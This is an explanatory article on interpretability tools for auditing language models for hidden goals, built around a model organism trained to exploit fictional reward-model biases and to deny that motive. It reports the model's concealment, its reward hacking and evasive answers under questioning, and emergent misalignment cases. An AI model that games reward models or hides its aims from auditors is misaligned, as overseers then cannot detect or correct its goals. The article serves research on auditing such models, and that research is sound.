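# Interpretability tools for uncovering hidden goals in language models

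## What a hidden goal is, and a model trained to have one

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant would. Both stages adjust billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well. Neither stage specifies why the finished model gives its answers, so two models can pass the same tests for different reasons. Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model, and one proposed use is to find those reasons when the explanation the model outputs is wrong or missing.

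A hidden goal here means an aim that shapes a model's behaviour across many situations and that the model does not disclose when asked. A model has an aim if it tends to produce whatever would bring about a certain result, given the information it has, even when the means differ from case to case. The term implies nothing about whether the model wants or experiences anything.

To test whether a method can find a hidden goal, researchers need a model that certainly has one, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Much of the later work on the subject uses this model or a copy of it.

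### Goals, habits, triggers and secrets

Suppose a model puts chocolate in a soup recipe. A hidden goal could explain this, but so could simpler things.

The model may have learned a habit. If training rewarded chocolate in recipes often enough, the model now adds it to recipes, but we can't infer from this how it writes poems or computer code. Or the chocolate may depend on a trigger, because someone trained the model to behave oddly only when a certain phrase or date appears in the prompt. Triggered behaviour can be dangerous, and people who don't know the trigger can miss it, but it may be only a fixed rule that links one condition to one response.

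A secret fact also differs from a hidden goal. A model trained to guard a password will refuse to reveal it, but the password doesn't affect the recipes it writes. Secret facts can still be part of a hidden goal, since a model that aims to please a judge needs information about the judge's tastes and may withhold it.

Published work does not always distinguish hidden goals from triggered behaviours. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes "hidden objectives" that researchers planted in Mistral and Qwen models using small add-on sets of weights. One add-on promoted a fictional dessert brand, another argued for Ptolemaic epicycles, and a third inserted advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each changed the model's answers to the prompts chosen for the audit but not to harmless control prompts. By the definition above, these are closer to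 triggered behaviours than to goals. They are also easier to recognise, because the dessert's name appears in the output, whereas a broad aim may have no topic of its own.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a goal or only habits by rewarding some behaviours that would serve the suspected goal and never rewarding the others. If the model has acquired the goal, both the rewarded and the held-out behaviours will become more common after training, whereas if it has learned habits, only the rewarded ones will.

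For the test to work, the model must have had some way of learning that the behaviours in *H* serve the goal, or it could not act on them. The behaviours in *H* must also have nothing in common with those in *R* except that they serve the goal. If a model was rewarded for putting chocolate in soup, for example, seeing it put chocolate in a salad would not be evidence of the goal, because a slightly broader habit of adding chocolate would produce the same behaviour.

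### Why asking is not enough

Asking a model what its goal is sometimes works, but its answer can be wrong even if nobody trained it to hide anything. A model's explanation of its earlier output is more generated text, and ordinary training does little to make that text accurately describe the computation that produced the output.

Training can also directly change how a model explains its behaviour. If admitting a certain motive scores badly, the model learns to admit it less often, but the behaviour itself may not change. Marks and colleagues asked their model why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, and it gave a vague reply about depth of flavour. A model with no hidden goal might say the same if it had misjudged which flavours go together, so the reply does not help an auditor tell whether a model has a hidden goal.

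### Activations, features and superposition

White-box methods use a model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. They start from activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every word or word fragment. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its output is one of these numbers.

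Neurons in a language model rarely correspond cleanly to concepts, according to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of the study. If each neuron did stand for one recognisable concept, an auditor could wait for the model to behave oddly and look up which neurons were active, which the summary describes as the plan for an ideal world. The usual explanation for the mismatch is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons.

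A toy case shows how this is possible. Take a layer with two neurons and three concepts, and give the concepts directions 120 degrees apart in the plane:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−½, √3/2)
- C = (−½, −√3/2)

When a text involves A alone, the neurons output (1, 0). Multiplying the output by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that concept is present. Here the readings are 1 for A and −½ each for B and C. Ignoring the negative readings leaves only A, which is correct. When A and B occur together, the output is (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which correctly identifies both concepts but at half strength. When all three occur together, the directions cancel to (0, 0), so every reading is 0.

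So three concepts can fit into two neurons as long as few of them are active at a time. This works well for a model because most texts involve only a tiny share of all concepts. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than it has neurons, and these interfere with one another much less than the three in the example. But sharing neurons makes the model harder to interpret. The first neuron's output changes with A, B and C, so its output alone doesn't show which of them is active.

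Interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a model's activations that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. One way to estimate features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features. The autoencoder does not label the features, so researchers usually label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active. These labels are human interpretations and may be too narrow or wrong.

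### Training a model to please reward models

Marks and colleagues based the goal on a known weakness in how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to imitate human ratings, and the assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and the assistant can learn to exploit those mistakes by giving answers that score well but that no person would prefer.

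Marks and colleagues wrote a list of 52 such mistakes, all fictional, and called them reward-model biases. For example, reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and Python code whose variable names break the language's usual style. They also supposedly favour poems followed by an extra verse about writing the poem.

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They first trained it on many synthetic documents, which a language model had written to look like ordinary web text such as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. The documents presented the 52 biases as established fact and credited their discovery to an invented Oxford study. This taught the model what reward models supposedly like, but according to Marks and colleagues, it did not by itself make the model exploit the biases.

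In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by supervised fine-tuning (training it to imitate example answers) and then by reinforcement learning. They held out the other five, including the extra verse after poems. The model had seen a description of that bias in the documents, but no stage of training rewarded it for writing the verse.

A model trained only this far does not have a hidden goal, because it readily says that it is trying to get a high reward-model score. So the researchers also trained it never to admit the reason for its odd behaviour, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. Concealing its goal then becomes another way for the model to get high scores.

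The effect of this kind of training is easiest to see in a public copy of the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, using the same synthetic documents. For the later stages they replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

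A user asked the model, before and after the concealment stage, why its earlier answer about photosynthesis had restated a percentage as odds and added documentary recommendations. Before concealment training, the model attributed both to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards, it said it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities and defended the documentaries as valuable suggestions.

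Sheshadri and colleagues also had another AI model, Claude, question the copy in 100 conversations at each stage of training. Claude devised its own strategies and could write the opening words of the copy's replies. Before concealment training, this questioning led to confessions. Afterward, the copy almost never confessed, even when Claude already knew the secret.

### What the held-out biases showed

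The original model passed the test for having a goal. As it trained on the 47 biases, it also exploited the five held-out ones more often and added the self-referential verse to more of its poems.

The argument from this result to a general aim depends on the 52 behaviours being unrelated. Adding chocolate to soup, for example, has nothing to do with writing rhymes about rhyming or naming variables in Python. Marks and colleagues argue that the only link among the behaviours is the model's information that reward models score them highly. If rewarding some of them makes the others more common, that information must be responsible, because a mere habit of adding chocolate would not have changed the poems.

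However, this behavior has another possible explanation. The synthetic documents described all 52 biases, including the held-out ones, so a model that had only learned to act out whatever those documents describe would also write the extra verse, even without a goal involving reward models.

In a second test, the researchers gave the model news articles, one of which revealed a preference that the training documents had never mentioned, such as a liking for bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer catered to that preference. Some versions attributed the preference to a reward model, and others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, over the course of training, the gap between how often the original Haiku model catered to the preference in the reward-model versions and in the others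 widened by 11 percentage points. The effect is modest, but an aim of pleasing reward models can explain it, while the list in the training documents cannot.

The Llama copy did less well here. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it on 46 biases and held out five. After training, it exploited the held-out biases more often, as the original had. But when they introduced preferences in the prompt, they saw only a small difference between reward models and other sources, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. They still conclude that the copy has internalised the objective, but the evidence is weaker than for the original. A narrower aim, tied to the biases in the documents, would fit the copy's results about as well.

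The replication also produced a model that failed the test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it with supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers instead of DPO. It then exploited the trained biases more, and the held-out biases less, than it had after training on the documents alone. If only the trained biases had been tested, it would have looked like a model with the goal.

They suggest that the fault lay in the training data. Their filter was meant to remove every example in which a held-out bias could have applied, but it probably missed some. The model would have learned from those examples to write a poem and stop. If so, the failure is evidence about the filter more than about supervised fine-tuning in general, which was also part of the original model's training. The failure does show that the held-out test can come out negative.

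### How far the model resembles a real case

A model organism is useful only if what researchers learn from it carries over to the models they are worried about. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which concerns a different model organism, suggests that researchers can be more confident of this if they build the organism through a process that might plausibly produce the real flaw. They can then expect its internal representations to match those of a model with the real flaw, at least roughly.

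The Marks model only partly meets that standard. Deployed systems do exploit errors in reward models, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite flattery of users as a common result. The synthetic documents are artificial, because a developer's training data would not normally contain a large set of texts spelling out the motive that the model later acquires.

Marks and colleagues accept that this may matter for every auditing method they tried. Because the documents state the motive, the finished model may be better able to state it too, whether or not it does so when asked. They saw a sign of this when they let the model generate text from an empty prompt and 2.4% of the samples revealed information about the biases. They attribute that figure entirely to how they trained the model, and expect it would have been about zero had they mixed the documents into the model's original training data.

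A goal that grew out of reinforcement learning alone might leave no such text in the model's output or training data. That limits what we can infer from the blind audit of this model, because the teams that succeeded did so by finding the documents.

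## Finding the goal through sparse features and training data

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training and asked them to look for hidden problems. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including a pretraining sample in which one document in 10,000 was a synthetic document about reward-model biases. All three found those documents and used them to identify the goal. On the fastest team, one researcher using SAEs took 90 minutes, while another team using SAEs took 11 hours. The third team, which had agreed not to use SAEs, took six hours. It searched the data for names and phrases it had noticed in training transcripts and the model's replies. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it had not found the goal after more than 14 hours. The teams differed in size and experience,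 so their times are weak evidence about which tool works best.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes x, a layer's activations for one word or word fragment, and processes it in two steps:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)
- Reconstruction: x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Training sets the matrices Wₑ and W_d and the lists of constants bₑ and b_d. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of z is zero or a positive number that gives the activity of one feature. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and the second step multiplies each direction by its feature's activity and adds up the results. The list z is usually much longer than x. The SAE that the Anthropic researchers used in their later analysis had a million features.

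Training looks for the values that make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the SAE's version of them. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. Researchers choose λ, the weight on the penalty.

The earlier toy case, with three concepts in two neurons, shows why the penalty is necessary. The directions A, B and C add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both A and 2A + B + C. An SAE could therefore reconstruct it perfectly with either z = (1, 0, 0) or z = (2, 1, 1). Without a penalty, both have the same loss. With it, the first adds λ to the loss and the second adds 4λ, so training favours the first, which contains only the concept present. Researchers also limit the length of the columns of W_d, because training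 could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Researchers then label each feature based on the passages that activate it most in a large collection of texts, sometimes with a language model drafting the description. If the collection lacks the texts that the feature responds to most specifically, the label will be too general. In the audit, the SAE teams' collection included the synthetic documents, so when they opened the right feature, they saw passages about reward-model biases.

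### Which features pointed to the goal

The fastest team ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that were most active on the final full stop, going through almost 200 before finding one about reward-model biases. After the game, the Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise with an SAE trained only on the pretraining sample, which had better features for this purpose. On the word "behaviors", a reward-model feature was the 6th most active of a million. When they summed each feature's activity over the whole sentence, it ranked 37th.

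That sentence is about AI and bad behaviour, so the feature may have responded only to the topic. The researchers therefore also tried texts in which an assistant shows one of the odd behaviours, with no mention of AI. They ranked the features on these texts by total activity and by steering effect. To measure the steering effect, they multiplied a feature's activity by 1 + α while the model processed the text, then by 1 − α, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the odd passage. With α = 4, the two factors are 5 and −3.

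The table gives the rank, out of a million, of the highest-placed feature about reward-model biases. The steering ranks are based on the absolute size of the effect at α = 4.

| Odd behaviour in the text | Rewarded in training? | Rank by activity | Rank by steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number after "gold" | Yes | 18 | 63 |
| Chocolate in an omelette | Yes | 18 | 5 |
| Exclamation marks in Portuguese | Yes | 40 | 16 |
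| Extra verse after a poem | No | 51 | 8 |
| Colour word in a Spanish story | No | 62 | 30 |
| Compliment to the user in Chinese | No | 27 | 3 |

With either ranking, an auditor who read the top 63 features for any of these texts would have come across the explanation, even for behaviours that training never rewarded. The steering results are less reliable than they look, because for some biases, strengthening a reward-model feature made the biased passage less likely, and the researchers could not explain why. They ignored the sign of the effect and used a large α because this worked best on these examples, so the same settings may not work on another model.

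Another approach needs no example of odd behaviour. The researchers asked the model 100 ordinary questions and checked which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because they hypothesized that the model might store its representation of the assistant there. Of the million features, 83 were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of the 83 were about reward-model biases. An auditor could easily read through 83 features. But the researchers formed this hypothesis only after noticing a reward-model feature on the marker, so a blind auditor might not have looked there.

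### Whether searching the documents did as well

An auditor with the training data could also search it directly, without using the model. Keyword searches worked when the auditor guessed the right topic. Half of the documents containing "AI model" were synthetic, but fewer than one in 400 of those containing both "movie" and "recommend" were.

Semantic search did better. It uses a small separate model to convert the query and every document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how close their lists are to the query's. When the Anthropic researchers searched for the fastest team's sentence, a synthetic document ranked 20th. One ranked first when they searched for "Always writing numbers with decimal places".

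Semantic search would have led the fastest team to the same documents without using the audited model at all, which weakens the case that SAEs won the game by extracting hidden knowledge from the model. The search succeeded because both the team's sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving badly, and the SAE feature may have been active on the sentence for the same reason.

But semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of a biased answer, such as a recipe containing chocolate, and it also failed on queries about the extra verse. A recipe for a chocolate omelette does not resemble an article about reward models, so the SAE could connect them only because the audited model did. This is the study's best evidence that the SAE revealed something about the model beyond what was in the text.

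This evidence comes from an analysis by people who already knew the hidden goal, though, and the SAE had been trained on the synthetic documents. *AuditBench* (2026) notes that models trained on such documents may also be unusually easy to analyze with interpretability tools.

### A feature in the open copy

Sheshadri and colleagues tried an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model and ordinary chats, without the documents. They added up each feature's activity on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, over all the prompts in their DPO data, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

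One of these features, number 30277, was active in chats where the copy quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active in the synthetic documents, on mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the copy had learned a shared mechanism for these behaviours.

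An auditor might not have recognised that this feature was related to the hidden goal. In the original Llama, the feature is mostly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning. Someone who labelled it from ordinary chats would probably have called it "technical content" and not looked further. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the list of biases and could check the feature against it. They did not run an auditing game and are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team uncover the goal.

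Auditors could also look for features that a suspect model has and other models lack. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* does this by training one shared set of features on four other models, using it to reconstruct the suspect model's activations as well as possible, and then training a second SAE on what is left over. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature of this second SAE matched the planted behaviour. An ordinary SAE and a crosscoder (a similar network trained on two models at once) were also tested on Mistral, and neither ranked the planted behaviour first. But these planted behaviours were narrow. An aim of pleasing reward models might be built mostly from concepts that other models share, which would leave less of it for the second SAE to find.

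### Ranking features by change and by effect

If an auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspect training, comparing the two versions narrows the search. OpenAI researchers did this in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving harmful answers in others. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

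The researchers trained an SAE on the base model behind GPT-4o and measured which features became more active after fine-tuning. One feature's activity rose notably more after training on wrong answers than on correct ones. The texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain, so they named it the "misaligned persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. These steering tests provide stronger evidence than the feature's label alone, but the model was not hiding its misalignment, which was visible to anyone who asked it for ways to make money.

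The features that change most need not be the ones that cause a behaviour, and auditors often have no earlier version to compare. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a method for a single model that ranks features by their estimated effect on its output. They estimate how much the loss on an answer (the negative logarithm of the answer's probability) would rise if a feature were reset to its average level:

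effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation on the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient, or how fast the loss changes as the activation changes. Suppose the activation along d is 3, its average is 1, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of increase. The estimate is then −(−0.5) × (3 − 1) = 1, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the answer roughly 2.7 times less likely. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same between 1 and 3, and it can be poor when the gradient changes. It saves computation because testing the SAE's two million features directly would require a separate run of the model for each one.

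To remove effects unrelated to misalignment, they subtracted each feature's score on an acceptable answer from its score on a bad answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over 35 such pairs. They steered the model with the top 100 features by this measure, and with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More features in the first group changed the model's behaviour.

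They repeated this on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and the same feature ranked first. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it made the model's answers provocative and aggressive. This affects how we interpret feature 30277 in the Llama copy. One feature can drive several apparently unrelated behaviours because they share a tone or style, so a shared feature is not by itself evidence of a shared goal.

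The method also needs bad answers to start from. An auditor would have to notice something wrong, such as the chocolate, before using the method to look for the cause, because otherwise there would be no pairs to compare.

### Tracing an answer to its training examples

The word "attribution" in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's title refers to features. Training-data attribution applies the same idea to training examples by estimating how an output would change if an example had been given more or less weight in training. Searching the data, by contrast, finds documents that resemble a query, so it can return documents that had no effect on the output and miss some that did.

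The Anthropic researchers point out that their SAE method is a kind of two-step attribution, because it links a behaviour to a feature and then the feature to the documents that activate it. Steering can test the first step, but the second is closer to a search, since a document can activate a feature without having caused the model to learn it.

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example directly. The standard formula for the influence of a training example on an output, called the query, is:

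influence = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

∇L, the gradient of the loss, lists how much the loss would rise if each of the model's weights increased slightly. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Counting a training example slightly more moves that minimum by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇L(example), and multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. A negative influence means that the query's loss falls and the output becomes more likely.

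Suppose a model has only two weights, the query's gradient is (2, 1), and H is the identity matrix, so it drops out. A training example with gradient (1, 1) has influence −(2×1 + 1×1) = −3, so it makes the output more likely. An example with gradient (−1, 0) has influence −(2×(−1) + 1×0) = +2, so it makes the output less likely.

The Hessian, H, can change these figures. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight, a single example moves that weight only a quarter as far, and the influences become −1.5 and +0.5. The first example is now three times as influential as the second, up from one and a half times. For a real model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers approximate it or sometimes replace it with the identity matrix. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use the identity in *Concept Influence* and note that this shortcut has had mixed results.

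When the goal is hidden, the auditor must also work out what to use as the query. If an auditor uses a soup recipe with chocolate in it, the top-ranked examples may just be other recipes with chocolate. Kowal and colleagues cite several studies in which influence methods favoured this kind of surface similarity. Instead of a single answer, they use a direction inside the model, such as an SAE feature, as the query and look for the training examples that would make it more active. An auditor who had found a suspicious feature could use this method to look for the training examples behind it. Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, and it matched or beat ordinary influence functions.

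Retraining is the most direct check on any of these scores. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Retraining without a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores did identify examples that mattered more than others, but removing those examples was not enough to fix the model.

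Other tests are less encouraging. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers planted a trigger in 5% of 5,000 training examples. Gradient-based methods were consistently poor at finding the poisoned examples because they closely resembled the clean ones, but a method that used the model's internal representations found nearly all of them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on controlled data and found that examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the property being traced.

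No published study appears to use training-data attribution to find a goal that a model conceals. The work on emergent misalignment traces behaviour that is visible in the model's output. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), for example, compares the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of the resulting harmful answers. The trigger study comes closer, but it started from a prompt that already set off the planted behaviour.

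### Auditing without the training data

An outside auditor will often be in the fourth team's position, with no training data to search or score. That team also lacked the model's weights, so we can't tell from its failure alone which lack mattered more. But the team that worked without SAEs succeeded with prompts and training data, and never used the weights it had. This suggests that the fourth team failed mainly because it lacked the data.

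Training data also helps an auditor rule out explanations. According to the Anthropic researchers, the fourth team could not rule out that the developer had simply trained the model to show each odd behaviour. The fine-tuning data would have helped, because it looked like ordinary chat and contained no demonstrations of some of the behaviours. Without it, the team had too many hypotheses to test and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours that came from the goal.

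An auditor who has the weights but not the data can still use an SAE, but must label its features using other texts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a search of an open document collection for texts that activated features linked to misalignment, because the researchers did not know what data the models' developers had used for pretraining. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. A substitute collection can work for themes like these, which are common in public writing. It would have been much less useful for the Anthropic model, because the invented Oxford study appeared only in documents that its researchers had written for it and had not yet released.

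## How attribution graphs traced the goal's effect on answers

The SAE work found features about reward-model biases that were active while the model gave its odd answers. It did not trace what activated those features, or how they led to an extra verse after a poem. An attribution graph can fill in some of these steps. It is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output for one prompt.

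### Replacing part of the model with features

Models like Claude consist mainly of attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each position. An SAE rewrites activations at a single point in the model, so it doesn't show how an MLP layer turned its input into its output. To show this, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a network of sparse features that stands in for the MLP layers.

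Each CLT feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, with incoming activations x_ℓ:

- Feature activities: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
- Predicted MLP output: ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices E and D so that the predicted outputs are close to the real ones. As in an SAE, a penalty keeps most features inactive.

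Researchers can then run the model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a small 18-layer model, using passages where the original model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The version with the CLT made the same top prediction about half the time. Its errors build up because an error in one layer's output carries into the next layer's input.

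To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model using a run of the original model on that prompt. They add error nodes, which hold the difference between each predicted MLP output and the real one. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, to those from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

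### Drawing and testing the graph

With the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another equals the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. These influences are the edges of the graph, and a feature's total input is the sum of the edges that lead to it.

Suppose a feature for closing remarks has a threshold of 2. It receives 1.2 from a reward-model feature (activity 2, weight 0.6), 0.9 from a poetry feature (activity 3, weight 0.3) and 0.4 from an error node. The total is 2.5, so the feature is active. Without the reward-model feature, the total would be 1.3 and the closing-remarks feature would stay at zero.

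Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They express each edge as a share of the total input to the node it enters, then multiply the shares along each path to the output. Here the reward-model feature supplies 1.2 of the 2.5 that reaches the closing-remark feature, or 48%. If the closing-remark feature supplies half the input to the output word, the reward-model feature has an influence of 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24 through this path. Its total influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and researchers label them and group similar ones by hand.

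The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by steering the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path in the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

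Such tests sometimes fail, though Lindsey and colleagues describe this as uncommon in their case studies. Another graph suggested that activating features for unfamiliar names would make the model decline to answer a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but the model did not decline.

### A feature that was active in every chat

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for the model with the hidden goal. The CLT's training text included the synthetic documents about reward-model biases, but no chats and no examples of the model exploiting a bias. In ordinary text and in the synthetic documents, one feature was active almost only on mentions of the invented Oxford study or the biases it described.

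They then tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements formatted as chats, with the human's and the assistant's turns labeled. The feature was active in all 100. When they removed the chat formatting but kept the wording, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and poems are the subject of one of the biases.

The researchers conclude that the model always recalls the biases when it writes as the assistant. This fits the earlier SAE result for the markers that open the assistant's turn. The contrast between the two formats also rules out question wording as the cause.

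This result does not show when the model came to link chats with reward-model biases. The synthetic documents discuss AI assistants at length, so the model may have made the link just from reading them, before any training rewarded it for exploiting a bias. Running the same 100 prompts on the model after it had trained on the documents, but before any later training, would help show whether it did. Lindsey and colleagues do not report doing so. A feature can also be active without affecting the answer, so they next examined particular answers.

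The researchers included five more features in this analysis. The texts that most activated these five were harder to interpret, so the researchers identified the features partly by the words they promoted and partly by the strong input they received from the first feature. All five were also much more common in chats than in the same questions without chat formatting.

### The extra verse and the 9-1-1 advice

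When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added the extra verse after it, which was one of the held-out biases. Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph for "And", the first word of one such addition. Features for chat formatting and AI activated the reward-model features. These and features for poetry then activated others that respond to closing notes and additions to a text that seems finished. Some of those raised the probability of "And now".

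The researchers then steered the original model from the end of the poem. Suppressing the reward-model features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%.

In the next case, the user asked for a list of top law schools, and the model changed the subject after giving it. In 50 sampled continuations, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes 42% of the time and encouraged the user to vote 56% of the time. Training had rewarded the voting advice but not the 9-1-1 advice. In the graph, the reward-model features and features for law together activated features for reporting to the authorities, for voting, and for phrases such as "by the way". Suppressing the reward-model features reduced the 9-1-1 advice to 6% and the voting advice to 0%.

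A behaviour that training rewarded and one that it did not reward therefore both depended on the same group of features, as we would expect if a shared aim produced them.

However, the law-school result may be partly circular. The five additional features counted as reward-model features partly because they directly promote words tied to biases such as voting and calling 9-1-1. If the researchers suppressed these five features along with the rest, some of the drop would have occurred even if the model had no general goal. The poem is better evidence because the listed biases do not include the extra verse.

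In this kind of test, the researchers go further than switching features off: they set each feature to a negative multiple of its original activity, which pushes the model away from the concept. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would add the verse if it lacked the features. Lindsey and colleagues do not report suppressing unrelated features equally strongly in these cases, which would have shown how much of the effect came from disturbing the model in general.

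### Chocolate as a habit

The third case concerned chocolate, which training had rewarded. A user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate". The reward-model features contributed only weakly to this answer, partly through features for baking ingredients. Most of the effect came from features that are active in recipes unrelated to chocolate, such as features for herbs. In this model, these features directly raised the probability of "chocolate".

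Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had also given the model a fixed habit, separate from its goal, of mentioning chocolate whenever the topic was a recipe. The habit and the goal both led to the same answer, and the test with held-out biases can't show how much each contributed to a particular rewarded answer.

Even so, suppressing the reward-model features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak influence can decide the outcome when two answers are close. Suppose the habit adds 2.0 to the score for chocolate, the goal adds 0.3, and vegetables score 2.1. Chocolate wins 2.3 to 2.1, but it would lose without the goal's 0.3, even though the habit supplied most of its score. A steering test that flips an answer therefore shows that the features made a difference, but estimating their share requires the graph.

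This matters for choosing which behaviour to trace. An auditor who had noticed only the chocolate could have drawn an accurate graph, found mostly features for herbs and soup, and concluded that the model had a harmless quirk. The extra verse points to the goal more clearly, probably because nothing in training encouraged a direct route from poems to the verse. But an auditor who doesn't know how the model was trained can't tell which behaviours will point clearly to the goal, and would have to trace several and look for features they share.

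### What the graphs did not test

When Lindsey and colleagues drew these graphs, they already knew the goal, which prompts would bring out the biases, which word to trace and which features to look for. Their study explains how a known goal affected three answers, but does not show that someone could discover an unknown goal this way. They make a similar point about another case in the same paper, where they used graphs to check whether the model's written arithmetic matched its actual computation. They say that because they had a clear guess beforehand, the experiment did not simulate a harder audit.

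Like the SAEs in the audit, the CLT benefited from training on the synthetic documents. The researchers warn that a CLT is less likely to learn features for obscure concepts. When it lacks the relevant features, error nodes dominate the graph, and nobody can label an error node or trace what caused it.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases are successes. A researcher can need more than an hour to understand a single graph. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred words or word fragments. Each graph also explains only one output word, which suits the soup answer but not a long answer whose reasoning is spread over several paragraphs.

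Two of the limits make concealment harder to explain. Because attention patterns are held fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one part of a prompt to another, but not why. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they are much better at explaining why a model wrote something than why it didn't. In the model's vague reply about chocolate in sushi, the important fact was that it failed to mention reward models. The three published cases trace how the model exploited biases, but none traces how it avoided admitting this.

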